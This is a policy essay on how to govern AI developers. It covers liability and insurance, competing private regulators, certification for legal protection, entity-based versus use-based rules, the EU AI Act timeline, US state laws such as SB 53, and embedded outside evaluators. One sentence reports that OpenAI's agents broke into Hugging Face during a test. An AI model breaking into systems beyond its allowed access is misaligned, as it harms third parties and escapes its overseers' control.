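| Third parties bear the harm | Liability | The firm has to count strangers' losses as its own | Victims must trace the harm to a firm, and courts usually act after the damage |
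| The seller couldn't pay | Compulsory insurance or minimum assets | More money is at stake, and an insurer has a reason to inspect | Insurers can cover only a tiny part of a catastrophe |
| Rivals punish care | Common minimum rules | A firm can be careful without falling behind | Rules go out of date and may not bind foreign rivals |
| There is no product | Oversight of the developer itself | Inspectors see the training, testing and internal use that customers never see | Inspectors need rare skills and access to secrets, and may grow too close to the company |

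Common rules work only if somebody enforces them. In the earlier game between two firms, the expected penalty for going fast had to exceed 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, 20. It also matters which company has to obey, because in Tsoy's model a rule for the provider may merely shift work to it from its customers.

Many systems need two remedies together, such as liability and insurance. Liability alone puts little pressure on a start-up with no assets, and few firms will insure against claims that nobody can bring. Other systems need no new remedy because their buyers already press for improvement. A bank that buys fraud-detection software, for example, can count the software's errors and bears most of the cost of missed fraud, so it has good reasons to demand a better version.

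Private companies can do much of the inspecting and pricing, even when government requires that work. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a range of policies from complete self-governance to government mandates with punishments. Two proposals from the middle of that range would use competition between private overseers.

### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two weaknesses in existing oversight. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but voters never chose them to decide how much discrimination or danger is acceptable. Their proposal divides the work:

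1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Every AI company in the field must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence.

A private regulator could write rules and collect fines as a public one does. It could also build technology, such as software that searches a robotaxi company's driving data for behaviour likely to cause accidents. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but all would have to achieve the same outcome. Officials might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

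AI companies would like to hire the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark (Jack Clark works at Anthropic) take this danger seriously, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the underfunded aviation officials who failed to supervise Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. They also accept that competition between regulators will fail if there are only two or three companies to regulate.

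The scheme therefore suits narrow products better than frontier laboratories. Robotaxi accidents happen often enough for the government to tell a good regulator from a bad one by counting them. Suppose laboratories under a strict regulator would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 years on average, and those under a lax one once in 100 years. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one a 90 per cent chance, so a clean record would do little to distinguish them.

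For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether each testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that the model is safe from misuse. This is a sensible substitute for counting disasters. But the government would have to find the necessary expertise, and the scheme was proposed partly because that kind of expertise is scarce.

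### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A frontier developer could choose to have a private body check whether it meets a heightened standard of care. In exchange, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for injury, though they could still rely on civil rights and consumer protection law. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, and could let several compete.

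The proposal excludes self-driving cars and robots because Ball tentatively thinks existing law suits them reasonably well. He wants special treatment for software that people can copy without limit and use for almost anything.

The offer is attractive only to a firm that fears being sued. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the firm worth $800 billion spent $2.1 billion on care and expected to lose another $1 billion to claims. It would therefore accept certification if the required care cost less than about $3.1 billion. Spending that much would cut the chance of the attack from 0.125 per cent to about 0.046 per cent, which is a large improvement, but the remaining risk would still be more than twice the best level for society. A certifier that required the $3.9 billion of care needed to reach the best level would have no customers.

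Without the threat of claims, the firm would have little reason to do more than a lax certifier required, so any requirement below $2.1 billion would leave the public in more danger than before. Victims would also lose the chance of compensation from the developer. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary of the plan on the forum LessWrong, notes that government oversight and periodic licence reviews are among the few restrictions on how the private bodies work. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and intends the arrangement only for the transition to advanced AI.

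### Duties that attach to the company

Lawmakers also have to decide what triggers a rule. It could be a use, such as screening job applicants, or a property of a model, such as the computing power used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favors regulating by company instead. Its rules might apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing.

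They argue that model thresholds are already failing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because its developers had trained it to reason before answering. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A developer could exploit these choices to keep a dangerous model just under the threshold.

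A company has less room to redefine itself. Entity-based regulation, which sets rules for the whole firm, could cover how a company guards its research secrets, watches for sabotage by its own staff, and handles models it never sells. It is therefore the best fit for laboratories without a product. It would also apply to few firms, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. They leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other rules.

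A spending threshold also has gaps. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a biology start-up with $50 million could train a model that designs toxins and escape the rules, while a retailer that spent heavily on product recommendations might have to comply. A laboratory might also stay under the threshold by moving work into a separate company, though a well-written law could count the whole group's spending. The start-up example supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that entity-based rules should not be the only ones.

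### The case for regulating uses

Many critics of rules on models and companies would regulate only what people do with AI. They argue first that harm depends on context. Either a bank or a thief could use a model to draft a letter asking a customer to confirm an account number, and nothing in the letter would show which one did.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but companies still have to build applications, and people and institutions have to change how they work. They think risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Where mistakes would be serious, safety concerns and regulators such as the US Food and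 Drug Administration slow deployment further, so officials should have time to write rules for each dangerous use. For example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty about the risks and make society more resilient to them.

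The best reply is that some harm happens before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule on hospital software or hiring tools would not have applied. A rule on use may also come too late if a model's weights are public and one user can do enormous damage. Deployment is also not always slow where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis alarm, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite to show how hard complex models are to validate. That counts against their forecast of slow deployment, though it is also a reason for better rules on hospital software, which they would presumably welcome.

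The second argument is that rules on models burden open research and favour incumbents. A developer that publishes its model's weights usually can't monitor users or stop them from removing safeguards, so a duty to prevent misuse could amount to a ban on publication. Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. A $5 million annual cost would add 0.05 per cent to the expenses of a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year, but 50 per cent to those of one that spends $10 million.

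Defenders of model rules reply that a high compute threshold spares small developers. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the models using the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators can also track who is training at that scale, because it takes scarce chips and energy. But a fixed threshold will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, so whether it keeps sparing small ones depends on how well it is updated.

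Use rules can burden small firms too. A shop that uses AI to sort job applications might need legal advice to comply with a rule on hiring software, and might decide not to use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules are often more onerous than rules on models. The worry about open models is harder to answer at the frontier, where a law can't easily protect free publication while controlling misuse. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed their added risks, but that this could change.

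The third argument is that existing agencies know their sectors. Medical regulators understand clinical trials and road regulators understand crashes, while a new AI agency would have to learn both. This is persuasive for narrow products, but no hospital or transport regulator is responsible for what happens inside an AI laboratory. Dozens of agencies might also each investigate the same fault in a model used across sectors. An agency that supervised the model's developer could find the fault once and warn the others.

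If existing agencies already constrain narrow AI products, the good record of many of these products doesn't show that market incentives alone are enough. This applies to medical devices, robotaxis, and software for lenders and employers, who must obey discrimination law whether or not they use AI. Products with few safety rules, such as Zillow's pricing algorithm, would be better evidence.

The case for rules on use is therefore strongest for narrow products and weakest for laboratories. Lawmakers can apply different kinds of rules to each, as they have in the European Union.

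### What is in force in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
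| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Europe's AI-specific duties thus reached general-purpose models well before most high-risk narrow products. The EU's reasons were practical, since both the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, even though the order seems to match the claim that market incentives can constrain only narrow products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if the standards are late again.

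A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported before the vote that critics expected companies to rush risky products out before the deadline. The final text kept the exemption. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains instead that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed the problem.

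The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, and they must tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do, which should help those firms see what the provider has left undone. Providers of open models are exempt from these two additional duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

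The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists additional duties for models with systemic risk: notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft. It also says the threshold of 10^25 operations is under review. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

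Some of these duties can apply to models that are unavailable outside the company developing them. Providers must notify the European Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Act's exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and order its provider to reduce risks or withdraw it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually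 Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

### What is in force in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects staff who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a laboratory with billions in revenue.

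New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

These laws turn some voluntary promises into legal duties, but they let each company decide most of what it promises. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company with a weak safety framework can comply by following it. The laws therefore help outsiders see the danger, but do much less to stop careful companies from falling behind less careful rivals.

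Congress does not appear to have overridden these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. ARI says the administration also regularly prevents laboratories from releasing frontier models, based on criteria it has not specified.

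The administration is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites the body that regulates US securities brokers as an example. Such an organisation could use the industry's expertise to set common rules quickly. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling.

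The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for the technology. A ban would remove the reward that drives the race, at least for companies subject to US law. But in November 2026 the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law.

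### Resident assessors and the trade commission

Two laboratories have given outside evaluators access without a law that requires it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

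A laboratory without a product needs this remedy, since the assessors may see what customers can't. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, leaving the market or the government to act on them. Anthropic's rivals also don't have to invite assessors.

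The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer its questions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry relies on the commission's long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it fits the broad sense of "alone", as does California's suit against OpenAI.

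That power could discourage companies from breaking public safety promises, because a company that misleads its customers about its safeguards may face legal action. It is less suited to protecting people who bought nothing and may never have read the promise. A company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, unless another law, such as SB 53, requires it to publish a framework.
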